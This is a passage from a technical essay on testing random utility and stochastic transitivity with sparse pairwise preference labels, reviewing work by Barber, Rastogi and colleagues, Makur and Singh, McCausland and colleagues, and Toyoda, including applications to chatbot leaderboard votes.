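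The argument also works without unanimity, which matters because a population with unanimous yet cyclic preferences may seem too strange to worry about. Suppose our coin picks a favourite in each pair, and 90% of raters choose it. A single label is still equally likely to go either way, and a cycle of favourites still violates the triangle inequality, since the three probabilities sum to 2.7, above the limit of 2. The same is true whenever more than 2/3 of raters choose each favourite.

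A better objection is that favourites aren't actually selected by tossing coins. If we know something about how choice probabilities on different pairs are related, we can rule out most of the awkward patterns in advance, but the resulting test depends on that knowledge. A researcher can also test for a specific violation, such as a theory's prediction of a particular cycle in each of three separate triples. Under random utility, all nine observed choices would match the prediction with probability at most (8/27)³, or 2.6%, so rejecting random utility when they all match is a valid 5% test. If each predicted choice has probability 0.9, the test's power is 39%. Averaging over many choice sets also relies on knowing the direction of the expected violations.

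### The same limit elsewhere in statistics

The swap between uncertain labels and fixed ones also limits what a confidence interval can achieve. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers inputs labeled 0 or 1, such as pairs of answers judged by a rater. The interval should contain the true probability of a 1 at a new input in, say, 95% of cases, whatever process produced the data. Barber proves that if inputs never repeat, any such interval must also contain the new input's label, which is always 0 or 1, in 95% of cases.

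If the true probability is 1/2 for every input, Barber's lower bound implies that 95% intervals have an average length of at least 0.95, while an interval covering every possible probability has length 1. The bound is the same for a hundred labels as for a hundred million. Methods that assume the probability varies smoothly from one input to the next can give much shorter intervals, but Barber points out that their results are invalid if the assumption is wrong.

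Even rare repeats can change this. A follow-up, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), compares the sample size n with M, roughly the number of distinct inputs. If M is far larger than n², the intervals cannot shrink below a constant width, but if M is far smaller than n², they may shrink towards zero. The square arises as it does in the birthday problem. If n labels fall at random on M equally likely inputs, the expected number of coincidences, where two labels share an input, is about n²/(2M). With 10 million possible pairs, 10,000 labels would produce about five coincidences and 100,000 would produce about 500.

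*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) finds a similarly sharp change between one observation and two when a researcher samples from many distributions that may all differ. One draw from each is enough to learn their average as efficiently as if every draw came from the same distribution. But with one draw from each, any test of whether that average is uniform needs at least as many draws as there are possible values. Two draws from each allow a test with fewer draws, as efficient as when the distributions are identical.

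The closest counterpart for preference data comes from Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. They test whether two populations have the same pairwise choice probabilities, for instance whether people who compare items directly produce the same results as people who rate each item separately. They measure the difference between the populations by averaging the squared differences in these probabilities over all pairs, and call a test successful if its worst-case rates of false alarms and missed differences sum to at most 1/3.

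If each population compares each pair at most once, no test succeeds for any average squared difference up to 1/4, which is equivalent to every probability being off by 50 percentage points. The proof uses the two cases described above. In the first, both populations flip fair coins. In the second, one population instead has fixed winners, each selected by a coin flip. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the two error rates sum to at least 1/2. The sum is in fact at least 1, the same as if the test ignored the data, because the data have the same distribution in both cases.

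Suppose each population compares each pair of items k times, where k is at least two, and there are d items. The test then succeeds once the average squared difference exceeds a constant divided by kd. This threshold falls towards zero as the number of items grows, even if k stays at two. The test statistic sums estimates of the squared difference for each pair, leaving out any pair that either population has compared only once.

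The bound of 1/4 applies when the choice probabilities can take any values. If both populations satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, most patterns of fixed winners are impossible and the proof no longer works. For that case, Rastogi and colleagues give a lower bound for single comparisons that falls towards zero as the number of items grows. This bound applies only to fast algorithms and depends on an unproved conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random graphs. But random utility does not imply strong stochastic transitivity, so a test of random utility cannot assume it.

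They also applied the test to real data. In six crowdsourcing experiments, workers either compared items or rated them, on questions such as how old a person in a photograph was. The 2,017 direct comparisons differed significantly from the 1,671 that the researchers derived from ratings (p = 0.003). The test found no significant change in the relative performance of teams in four European football leagues between two seasons (p = 0.971). Two teams in a league meet only twice a season, once at each ground, so the football data barely meet the test's minimum. If home and away matches counted as different comparisons, each would occur at most once per season and the test could not be used.

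### Why a square needs two labels

The Bradley-Terry model is much narrower than random utility, but existing tests of it also need at least two labels per pair. In Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, each option has a positive score, and option j beats option i with probability P = s_j/(s_i + s_j). This is the same as saying that (s_i + s_j)P − s_j equals zero. To measure how far the data depart from the model, one can square this expression and add up the results over all pairs. The square is

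(s_i + s_j)²P² − 2s_j(s_i + s_j)P + s_j².

The scores can be estimated from the data as a whole, but the researcher also needs estimates of P and P² for each pair. If j wins Z of k comparisons, Z/k is a good estimate of P. Squaring it does not give a good estimate of P², because chance variation in Z/k raises the average of its square. Makur and Singh instead use

Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

This is the proportion of pairs of labels in which both labels favour j. For example, if j wins three of four comparisons, three of the six possible pairs of labels consist of two wins, so the estimate is 1/2. Any two independent labels both favour j with probability P², so the estimate is right on average. When k is 1, there are no pairs of labels and the formula becomes 0/0, so the statistic drops every pair of options that raters have compared only once.

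No estimator based on one label can have an average equal to P² for every P. It can take only two values, f(1) if j wins and f(0) if it loses. Its average is therefore P × f(1) + (1 − P) × f(0), which is linear in P, while P² is not. Fixed winners and coin flips have the same average P across pairs but different averages of P², so single labels cannot separate them.

Makur and Singh wanted a test that works with k = O(1) comparisons per pair, where k need not grow with the number of options n. Their theorem on the test's performance requires k to be at least 2, so it does not cover a single comparison per pair. When every pair of options is compared, the smallest departure from Bradley-Terry that the test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), and they prove that no test can improve on this rate.

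Makur and Singh's later test of independent-noise models, which they call generalized Thurstone models, needs even more repetition. They divide each pair's comparisons into two halves to keep the estimated scores independent of the test statistic. They fit the scores to one half and calculate the statistic, which contains the same Z(Z − 1) term, from the other. A pair needs at least three comparisons to contribute, one for fitting and two for testing, and the theorem that guarantees the test's performance assumes at least four.

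They applied this test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which ranks language models using people's votes between two models' responses. Using the models with the most data, they repeated the test over many random divisions of the comparisons. Only about 10% of the results exceeded the threshold for rejecting Bradley-Terry for small groups of models, compared with about 60% for the 21 most frequent models. These divisions all reuse the same votes, so the 60% is not a probability that Bradley-Terry is false, but it suggests that the fit worsens as the group grows.

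The leaderboard has enough repeated choice sets only because the options are models. Thousands of voters can compare the same two models, but on different prompts and with different responses. If the options were the responses, few pairs would recur.

### What a second label adds

Suppose two raters, drawn independently from the same population, label each pair. They always agree on a pair with a fixed winner, and they agree half the time if they are flipping fair coins. In general, when one option has probability P, the agreement rate is P² + (1 − P)². This is smallest at P = 1/2, so any departure from 1/2 on any pair raises the expected agreement.

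Five pairs can be enough to distinguish fixed winners from coin flipping. Under coin flipping, all five agree with probability 1/32, or about 3%, so rejecting coin flipping when they all agree is a valid 5% test. If the winners are fixed, all five pairs agree and the test always rejects. If each favourite wins 90% of the time, the agreement rate is 82%, and 13 pairs give a power of about 80%. If each favourite wins only 2/3 of the time, the rate is 56%, and the same power requires about 500 pairs.

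If the question concerns a population, the second rater must be a different person, because a rater with settled preferences will give the same answer twice even when the population is evenly split.

High agreement alone does not contradict random utility, because raters who all share one order also agree perfectly. The researcher has to combine agreement with the pattern of winners. The ten options used earlier form 120 triples. With one label per pair, raters who flip fair coins make each triple cyclic with probability 1/4, so the expected number of cyclic triples is 30. Random utility is true of these raters. If a coin flip instead fixes each pair's winner for all raters, the expected number is also 30.

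If each pair is labelled twice, we can count only the triples in which both sets of labels form the same cycle. Under random utility, the probability of this is at most (8/27)² + (1/27)², or about 9%, so the expected count is at most 10.7. If each pair has a fixed winner, the count is still 30, because the second labels repeat the first. The two explanations now make different predictions, though a usable test must also allow for chance variation around these averages.

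For a single triple, two labels per pair are still too few to reject random utility at the 5% level. The table shows the results when every label follows the same predicted cycle, or when x is always chosen from {x, y, z} and y is always chosen from {x, y}. The Bayes factors use the same uniform priors as before.

| Labels per choice set | Highest probability of a unanimous cycle under random utility | Highest probability of a unanimous reversal under random utility | Bayes factor for the triangle inequality after a unanimous cycle |
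|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 25% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 6.3% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.14 |

A second label is therefore useful mainly when it is collected on many pairs. Rastogi and colleagues make the same point about their test. Estimating every probability accurately requires the number of comparisons per pair to grow with the logarithm of the number of items, whereas detecting a given average difference requires fewer comparisons per pair as items are added, down to the minimum of two. A researcher can therefore learn that a collection of probabilities differs from a hypothesis while knowing very little about any one of them.

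Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, work out how much small amounts of repetition reveal. In their introductory example, many coins are flipped twice each. About a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, a quarter heads then tails, and a quarter tails then heads. Almost all the coins must then be close to fair. Heads and tails are about equally common overall, so the average probability of heads is about 1/2, and if that probability varied much between coins, matching results would outnumber mixed ones. Even a coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably close to fair, although it looks biased from its own two flips.

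More generally, Tian and colleagues show that with t flips per coin, one can learn only the first t moments of the biases (the average bias, the average squared bias, and so on up to the tth power). One flip gives only the average, while a second adds the average square, which is enough to work out how much the biases vary but not the full shape of their distribution. However many coins there are, any estimate of that distribution has a worst-case average error of more than 1/(4t), which is 1/4 for one flip and 1/8 for two. The error here is how far one would have to shift the estimated biases to match the true ones.

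For example, suppose raters compare an older answer with a newer one on many prompts. In one population, the newer answer wins with probability 25% on half the prompts and 75% on the other half. In a second population, it wins with probability 37.5% on four fifths of the prompts and is certain to win on the remaining fifth. With two labels per prompt, both populations produce two wins for the newer answer on 31.25% of prompts, two losses on 31.25%, and a split on 37.5%, so the researcher cannot tell whether any prompt has an answer that is certain to win. With three labels per prompt, the results differ slightly, with the newer answer winning all three comparisons on 21.9% of prompts in the first population and 24.2% in the second.

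## When can different choice sets stand in for repetition?

When each choice set has only one label, choices from different sets can sometimes replace a second label for the same set. This requires something that links the sets, such as a rater who keeps one preference order or a theory that predicts the direction of any violation. Some of these links allow a test of random utility itself, while others only allow a test of a narrower hypothesis.

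### One person with a fixed order

A single cyclic triad is enough to refute the idea that a rater makes no mistakes and keeps one preference order from the first question to the last.

Larger choice sets work the same way. If a rater takes x from {x, y, z}, they rank x above y, so taking y from {x, y} would contradict that ranking. Economists call such checks revealed-preference tests. An analyst draws an arrow from each chosen option to every option the rater rejected in the same set. A fixed order fits the choices exactly when the arrows contain no cycle. One cycle in one person's answers therefore refutes the population reading of random utility, even if the population's choice probabilities satisfy every inequality.

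In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith showed how to count cyclic triads from the number of times each option wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it beats. Adding these up gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cyclic. With n options, the number of cyclic triads is

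T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

For example, suppose a rater compares ten options and follows one order, except that they choose the worst option over the best. The numbers of wins are 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which give 112 transitive triples out of 120. That one choice makes the other eight cyclic. If the rater had reversed two neighbours in the order instead, there would be no cycles, because the answers would fit a slightly different order. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting cyclic triples only by simplicity and convenience. The example supports his objection, since the count depends heavily on which choice is out of line.

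To compare raters, Kendall and Babington Smith divided each rater's number of cycles by the largest number possible and subtracted the result from 1. This coefficient of consistency is 1 for a rater with no cycles and 0 for one with as many as possible. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) calculated it for three language models that judged which of two people should have priority for homelessness services or emergency care. They also measured how well the rankings from separate runs agreed. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency, but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable. In the extreme case, a judge that draws a new random order for each run is perfectly consistent within every run, yet its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next.

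Raters make mistakes, so we should expect some cycles. Suppose a rater has a fixed order but picks the lower-ranked option with probability e, independently on every pair. One of the two possible cycles requires one mistake and the other requires two, so a triad is cyclic with probability e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). With a 5% error rate and ten options, the expected number of cyclic triads is 5.7. This rater still satisfies random utility, because their choice probabilities are the same as those of someone who follows the fixed order with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise draws an order uniformly at random.

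A theory can also link choice sets that have no options in common. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. In the Allais paradox, a person chooses once between lotteries p and q, and once between two other lotteries that differ in the same way as p and q. Under expected utility, the difference in value is the same for both pairs, so a person with fixed utilities who chooses p from the first pair and q's counterpart from the second violates the theory.

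*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) sets out the general condition, which Fishburn proved in 1975. For each choice, we subtract the rejected lottery's probabilities from the chosen lottery's. Some utility function fits the choices if and only if no weighted average of these differences is zero. In the Allais paradox, the two differences point in opposite directions, so some weighted average of them is zero.

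Such tests depend on well-chosen questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, expected utility fits the data with probability one, whatever people choose. In the choices13k dataset, whose designers drew lotteries at random, none of the 4,741 participants in the analysis faced questions that could have revealed a violation of expected utility. When Lim and Strzalecki also required that people prefer more money to less, 2,035 participants could have violated the combined theory, and 414 did.

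### Averages with a direction fixed in advance

If a different rater labels each choice set, we can't check whether any one rater's choices are inconsistent. But even with one label per set, labels from many sets give a good estimate of the average of their choice probabilities. This is enough to test a linear inequality, because one that holds for every choice set also holds for the average across sets, just as one that holds for every person also holds for the average across people.

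Suppose an experiment uses many product triples, each with a target, a competitor and a decoy that should make the target look better. For each triple, one randomly chosen person sees the target and competitor, and another sees all three products. Regularity implies that the target's average share is no higher with the decoys than without them. If the decoys raise it from 50% to 60%, about 300 triples give a one-sided 5% test 80% power. The usual two-proportion test remains valid when the probabilities differ between products, because these differences make the counts less variable than the test assumes. The result would be evidence against random utility, although nobody would know the choice probabilities for any particular product.

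The proof that single labels cannot guarantee detection doesn't rule this out, because it relies on violations whose directions are unknown. The averaged test needs a known direction. Adding the decoy changes the probabilities of the target and the competitor, and the two changes always add up to minus the decoy's own probability. If the researcher tossed a coin to decide which product to call the target, the expected change in the target's probability would be minus half the decoy's probability, which is never positive and so never violates regularity.

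The triangle inequality works in the same way. Under random utility, the three choice probabilities around a predicted cycle add up to at most 2. If each predicted choice has probability 80%, the sum is 2.4, and about 25 separate triples, with one label per pair, give 80% power. But choosing the direction of each triple by coin flip always gives an expected sum of 1.5, because the sums for the two directions add up to 3.

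Averaging can also hide violations when the researcher has predicted their direction. Suppose decoys raise the target's share by 10 percentage points in a fifth of triples and lower it by 5 points in the rest. The average change is a fall of 2 points. Regularity allows the falls, and some are expected because a new option usually takes customers from the existing ones. The average reveals the violations only if they outweigh these ordinary losses. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, warn that documented departures from the logit model often conflict in direction and size. For example, a third option that closely resembles the target may take most of its share from the target, whereas a clearly inferior decoy may raise the target's share. A test that averages over both kinds of option could detect no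 effect.

Cycles can also cancel between raters, if some raters cycle in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, warns that tests of the triangle inequality can lead to false conclusions about transitivity when participants have different true preferences.

Psychologists have long tested for violations in a predicted direction. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), participants chose between five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5 to $4. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, but to take the better odds when the gambles were far apart. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early choices fitted this pattern. Six of them then violated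 weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Random choice would have produced violations equally in both directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But, as with the doctoral student and her adviser, random utility could still be true of these six students.

### Counting cycles without a direction

When there is no prediction to follow, a researcher can count cycles in both directions. Let p, q and r be the choice probabilities around a triple, and let s be their sum. If the three choices are independent, the probability of a cycle is pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r). For a given sum, both products are largest when the three probabilities are equal, so the probability of a cycle is at most

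(s/3)³ + (1 − s/3)³ = 1 − s + s²/3.

Random utility requires s to be between 1 and 2. Over that range, the expression is lowest in the middle, at 1/4, and highest at the ends, at 1/3, so the expected share of cyclic triads under random utility is at most 1/3. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove this bound in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*. They also prove that the maximum is 8/27 when the options' utilities are independent of one another, as with Efron's dice.

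Choices made by coin flip form a cycle 1/4 of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot produce cycles more often than that. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around a triple multiply to 1, so the two possible cycles are equally likely. The product of their probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × r(1 − r), which is at most 1/64, so each cycle has probability at most 1/8. An expected share of cycles between 1/4 and 1/3 would contradict Bradley-Terry but not random utility.

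Suppose the researcher collects separate triads, with no options in common, and a different rater labels each pair. If the true share of cyclic triads is 40%, a one-sided 5% test of the 1/3 limit needs about 320 triads, or 960 labels, to have 80% power. With that many triads, the test rejects random utility when more than about 38% of them are cyclic. A true share of 40% would arise if every triad had a cycle of favourites and each favourite won 72% of the time. If each favourite won 80% of the time, about 40 triads would be enough, or 25 if the researcher knew the direction of each cycle.

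This test counts cycles in both directions, so they don't cancel out, but transitive triads can still hide cyclic ones. If everyone follows the same cycle in 30% of triads and the same order in the other 70%, the share of cycles is 30%, which is below the limit even though the violations are as severe as possible.

Comparing every pair among ten options takes only 45 choices and covers 120 triples, but those triples cannot all be cyclic at once. The number of cycles is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Even then, each option beats about half of the others and forms a transitive triple with every two options it beats. Pokharel and colleagues give the maximum number of cyclic triads as n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of options and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. As a share of all triples, this is (n + 1)/(4(n − 2)) for odd n and (n + 2)/(4(n − 1)) for even n.

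| Options | Triples | Most cyclic triads possible | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 120 | 40 | 33.3% |
| 11 | 165 | 55 | 33.3% |
| 21 | 1,330 | 385 | 28.9% |

The highest possible share of inconsistent triples is exactly 1/3 for ten or eleven options, and lower for more. A test that rejects random utility only when the share exceeds 1/3 can never reject it with ten or more options. With fewer options, the triples still share labels, so the researcher cannot treat them as independent observations. These maximum shares assume that raters cannot declare ties. If they can, *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) gives a higher maximum. With four options, all four triples can then be inconsistent, instead of at most two.

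Drawing separate triads at random from a large collection doesn't avoid the problem. The expected share of cycles among them is the same as the share in the whole collection, which for 100 options is at most 26%. Pokharel and colleagues show that the same holds when raters compare a random selection of pairs. If each pair has a one-in-ten chance of being compared, only one triple in 1,000 has all three of its pairs compared, but the share of cycles among those triples still matches the share in the whole collection on average. The researcher therefore needs some reason to expect cycles in the 320 triads used in the earlier calculation.

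In Tversky's second experiment, the pooled share of intransitive triples is evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, but not against random utility. Fifteen students, again selected for their earlier choices, compared five hypothetical college applicants and saw each pair three times. Using the majority choice for each pair, Tversky found that 30.7% of triples were intransitive, significantly more than the 19.9% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. Random utility can produce an even higher share. Suppose a student draws a new order for each question, with equal probability, from abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd. The majority choices then form a cycle in 34% of triples on average. This is above 1/3 because the more probable option in each pair wins a majority of three choices more often than it wins a single choice.

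### Shared scores and features

A model that gives each option a score links all the pairs in which that option appears. Thirty options form 435 pairs, but their scores have only 29 independent differences, so the model's prediction for one pair depends largely on choices from the others. A researcher can test the model by adding up the gaps between its predictions and the choices across all pairs. If options never recur, the model can link them through their features instead. For example, it might score chatbot answers by length and accuracy, with the same weights for every answer. But a bad fit may then mean only that the scoring formula is wrong.

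Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests of this kind for numerical comparisons, such as the margin by which one team beats another. They test linear stochastic transitivity, the hypothesis that the expected margin between two options equals the difference between their scores. The basic test estimates the scores by least squares, then adds up the squared gaps between each pair's average margin and its fitted margin, weighting each square by the pair's number of comparisons.

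This hypothesis is much stricter than an absence of cycles. If a beats b by 5 points on average, b beats c by 5, and a beats c by 4, the order is transitive, but the hypothesis is false because it requires a to beat c by 10.

The test can be far more powerful than counting cycles. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and a few inconsistent triads, it detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for Kendall and Babington Smith's count. Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of NBA basketball and rejected linear stochastic transitivity at the 5% level in every season.

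On a comparison graph without cycles, the scores fit perfectly, so the test has no power. With only one comparison per pair, each squared gap also combines random noise with any real departure from the model, and the two can't be separated without repeats. Singh and Davidov therefore need to know either the variance of the noise or, in advance, which small group of options might violate the model, so that they can estimate the noise from the remaining options. In simulations with six such options known among 30 to 200, and one comparison for about half of all pairs, the power was between 42% and 55%. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that these options are typically unknown in practice, and that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

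For choices without margins, Singh and Davidov only sketch a Bradley-Terry version, which compares the observed share of wins with the fitted probability. They do not consider it fully satisfactory, because it doesn't account for the data being binary. With a single label per pair, the observed share is either 0 or 1, so if the fitted probability is 1/2, the squared gap is 1/4 whichever option wins. For evenly matched options, the total is therefore the same whatever the raters choose.

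Seshadri and Ugander study how many choices any test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would need. IIA requires the ratio between two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every choice set that contains both. Only the multinomial logit model satisfies IIA, and when every choice set is a pair, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof compares a model in which all options in a choice set are equally likely to be chosen with a large family of models that depart from it slightly. Each departure raises some probabilities and lowers others around the cycles in the data, while leaving every option's overall popularity unchanged. Each cycle can run in either direction, so there are too many possible departures for a test to look for them all with few choices.

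If the data may include every subset of n options, the number of choices needed to test IIA grows at least about as fast as 2^(n/2), which doubles each time two options are added. If the data include only pairs, the number grows at least in proportion to n/δ², where δ measures the distance from IIA. Seshadri and Ugander do not offer a test that reaches these lower limits. They also assume that every choice set in the collection has some chance of being observed, because otherwise a violation could occur only in a set that never appears in the data.

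The limit for pairs doesn't show that a test could work without repetition, because when pairs are chosen at random, the first repeat appears after about n labels. This is true even though n options form about n²/2 pairs, most of which would have no label at that point. With 1,000 options, 1,000 labels produce about one repeat on average.

None of these tests or limits is about random utility in general. In the first table of shares, for example, a and b are equally likely to be chosen when they are the only options, but when c is also available, a's probability is 40% and b's is 30%. This violates IIA, even though the choices come from a random utility model by construction. Seshadri and Ugander's limits also don't carry over to tests of random utility, because their proof for pairs uses departures from equal probabilities, and a random utility model fits these too when they are small enough.

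## What do the established tests assume, and what have they found?

Researchers usually test random utility itself, rather than a narrower model, by collecting repeated choices from the same choice sets. Some ask one person each question many times, and others ask many people each question. They then check whether the observed choice shares violate the inequalities implied by random utility by more than chance can explain. That margin depends on how the choices were generated, so every such test relies on a few assumptions about that process.

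### The conditions

Tests that rely on one person's repeated choices assume that the person's choice probabilities for a given set stay the same throughout the session. This is doubtful, because people learn and get tired. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each, without feedback. At the end, 57.5% chose in line with a single strict preference order, nearly twice as many as at the beginning. But Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, gave 204 people the same 12 pairs of lotteries twice, 50 questions apart, and the share of risky choices changed by only 0.4 percentage points. Both results can be true, because people can become more consistent without becoming more or less cautious on average.

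The choices must also be independent. Once we know the choice probabilities, one answer should not help us predict another, whether the other answer is to a repeat of the same question or to a different one.

A third condition is that the same distribution of preferences must generate the choices from every choice set. This is part of the random utility hypothesis, but a badly planned session can violate it. Suppose the doctoral student had offered his adviser a and b only on days when her order was abc, b and c only on days when it was bca, and c and a only on days when it was cab. She would have chosen a over b, b over c and c over a every time. The three probabilities would sum to 3, above the limit of 2, even though her order was transitive every day. Asking the questions in random order avoids this. When different people answer different questions, the experimenter must also assign people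 to questions at random.

Finally, many tests use approximations that are only accurate with enough observations. If someone chooses a over b with probability 0.9, there is a 53% chance that they will choose a the first six times. The estimated probability is then 1 and its estimated standard error is 0, so a test based on the normal distribution would treat a rough estimate as exact.

### Why the ordinary chi-squared test fails

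A standard way to test a hypothesis about probabilities is to find the values the hypothesis permits that are closest to the observed shares, and measure the squared distance between the two in units of sampling error. If the hypothesis specifies exact values, chance almost always moves the observed shares away from them, and in large samples the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution.

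An inequality is different because the observed shares can satisfy it strictly. Suppose a's probability is the same in the full set as in the pair, so regularity only just holds. In about half of all samples, a's observed share will be lower in the full set, so the inequality is satisfied and the distance is zero. In the other half, the squared distance follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct threshold for a 5% test is therefore 2.71, not the usual 3.84.

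If two inequalities only just hold and chance affects them independently, the observed shares satisfy both in a quarter of samples, violate exactly one in half of samples, and violate both in the remaining quarter. The test statistic then follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, called a chi-bar-square distribution. The threshold rises to 4.23 with two such inequalities and 5.43 with three. Inequalities that hold comfortably don't affect the threshold in large samples.

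The researcher doesn't know which inequalities only just hold. Using the threshold for one such inequality when there are two would raise the rate of false rejections from 5% to about 11%. Assuming the least favourable case guards against this but makes real violations harder to detect. The Block-Marschak inequalities also share many of the same choice probabilities, so their sampling errors are not independent and the simple probabilities of one half and one quarter no longer apply.

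### The Bayes factor test

McCausland and colleagues avoid the choice of a threshold by comparing two models of one person's choices. In the first, the choice probabilities can take any values. In the second, they must satisfy every Block-Marschak inequality. The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, here a probability distribution over complete systems of choice probabilities that excludes none of them.
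2. Draw many systems from the prior and calculate the proportion that satisfy all the inequalities.
3. Update the prior using the person's choices, draw again, and calculate the new proportion.
4. Divide the new proportion by the old one.

The result is the Bayes factor in favour of random utility. For example, if the proportion rises from 6% to 12%, the Bayes factor is 2. The test uses the exact probability of the observed counts, so it doesn't need a large number of choices. However, it requires a prior, which affects the result to some extent.

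As with the triangle inequality, one person's choices can provide only limited evidence for random utility, because the new proportion cannot exceed 100%, but there is no such limit on evidence against it. Under the main prior used by McCausland and colleagues, about 6% of systems satisfy the inequalities, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed about 17 (a natural logarithm of 2.815), however many choices the person makes. They grade their results on a widely used scale on which evidence is "strong" when the logarithm is at least 3, so one person's data cannot provide strong evidence for random utility under this prior.

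### What 141 people chose

McCausland and colleagues ran the test on 141 people at the University of Missouri. The options were five lotteries from Tversky's 1969 experiment, with the prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Five options form 26 choice sets of two or more, and each participant chose six times from each set, making 156 choices in total. Since the data covered every choice set, they could in principle reveal any violation of random utility.

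The experimenters mixed in 40 distractor trials, which used other lotteries, to disguise the repeats. Each person saw the 196 questions in a different random order, and the experimenters balanced the lotteries' positions on the screen for sets of two and three. Participants received $10 and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. In the second of the two groups, the median session took just over 13 minutes, or about four seconds per question.

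Some distractor trials also served as attention checks. One lottery had both the highest prize and the best chance of winning, and another had the lowest of each. 100 participants never rejected the best lottery or chose the worst, and only 15 made more than one of these errors. The analysis included all participants.

| Logarithm of the Bayes factor for random utility | Bayes factor | Participants |
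|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.37 to 1 | 17 |
| −3 to −1 | 0.05 to 0.37 | 5 |
| Below −4 | Below 0.02 | 4 |

The evidence against random utility was strong for four participants. The Bayes factor favoured random utility for 115, but for 93 of these its logarithm was below 1, which the grading scale describes as "not worth more than a bare mention." Even for the other 22, the proportion of systems of choice probabilities satisfying the inequalities rose only from about 6% to about 20%. One reason is that the choices of someone who always follows the same preference order satisfy 75 of the 80 inequalities with equality, so after six observations per set, many systems of probabilities close to that person's choices still violate at least one of them.

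The results for individuals are much more informative when combined. McCausland and colleagues compared a model in which nobody's probabilities are restricted with one in which each person has a 90% chance of satisfying random utility. The log Bayes factor was 57 in favour of the second model, an average of 0.4 per person. Models that set this chance between 80% and 96% did almost as well. McCausland and colleagues conclude that a large majority of participants, but not all, satisfied random utility.

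This conclusion comes from comparing random utility with an alternative in which it would hold for only about one person in 17. The data barely distinguished random utility from regularity, a weaker condition when there are more than three options. About 73% of the systems that satisfy regularity also satisfied random utility, both before and after the researchers took the choices into account. The favourable results are therefore mostly evidence that adding options rarely raised the probability of choosing an existing one.

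McCausland and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight other priors. The evidence against random utility remained strong for the participants who had violated it. For the other participants, the size of the Bayes factor varied, but it rarely went from favouring random utility to opposing it.

### Tests of weak stochastic transitivity

In an earlier experiment, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober had 18 people choose 20 times from every pair of five lotteries. Twenty repetitions are enough to provide some evidence about weak stochastic transitivity, which depends on whether each choice probability is above or below 1/2. McCausland and colleagues describe a Bayes factor analysis of these data in which only two of the 18 people's choices provided evidence worth mentioning against the condition, with log Bayes factors of −1.76 and −3.19. They did not test weak stochastic transitivity on their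 own 141 participants because six choices per pair were too few.

The usual test takes weak stochastic transitivity as its null hypothesis, so failing to reject it is not evidence that transitivity holds. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead makes the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity is false, so a rejection supports transitivity.

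For each set of three options, the test measures how strongly the data contradict a majority cycle in each direction. The test statistic is the smallest of these measurements, because a single cycle anywhere violates the condition. The test rejects intransitivity if the statistic exceeds 4.23, the same threshold as for two inequalities that only just hold. The hardest case for the test is when two pairs are evenly split and everyone agrees on the third. Toyoda proves that adding more options never makes the error rate worse than it is for three options, so the same threshold works for any number of them.

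The test needs many comparisons of each pair when preferences are close. With three options, if the favoured option in each pair wins 60% of the time and the observed shares match the true probabilities, the statistic reaches the required 4.23 only after about 105 comparisons per pair. In Toyoda's simulations, which used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the error rate stayed close to 5% in the hardest case. With a single comparison per pair, the statistic cannot exceed 1.39, so the test cannot confirm transitivity.

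Toyoda's test also concerns weak stochastic transitivity rather than random utility. With enough data, it would correctly confirm that the choices of the doctoral student's colleague satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, even though they contradict random utility.

### The bootstrap test

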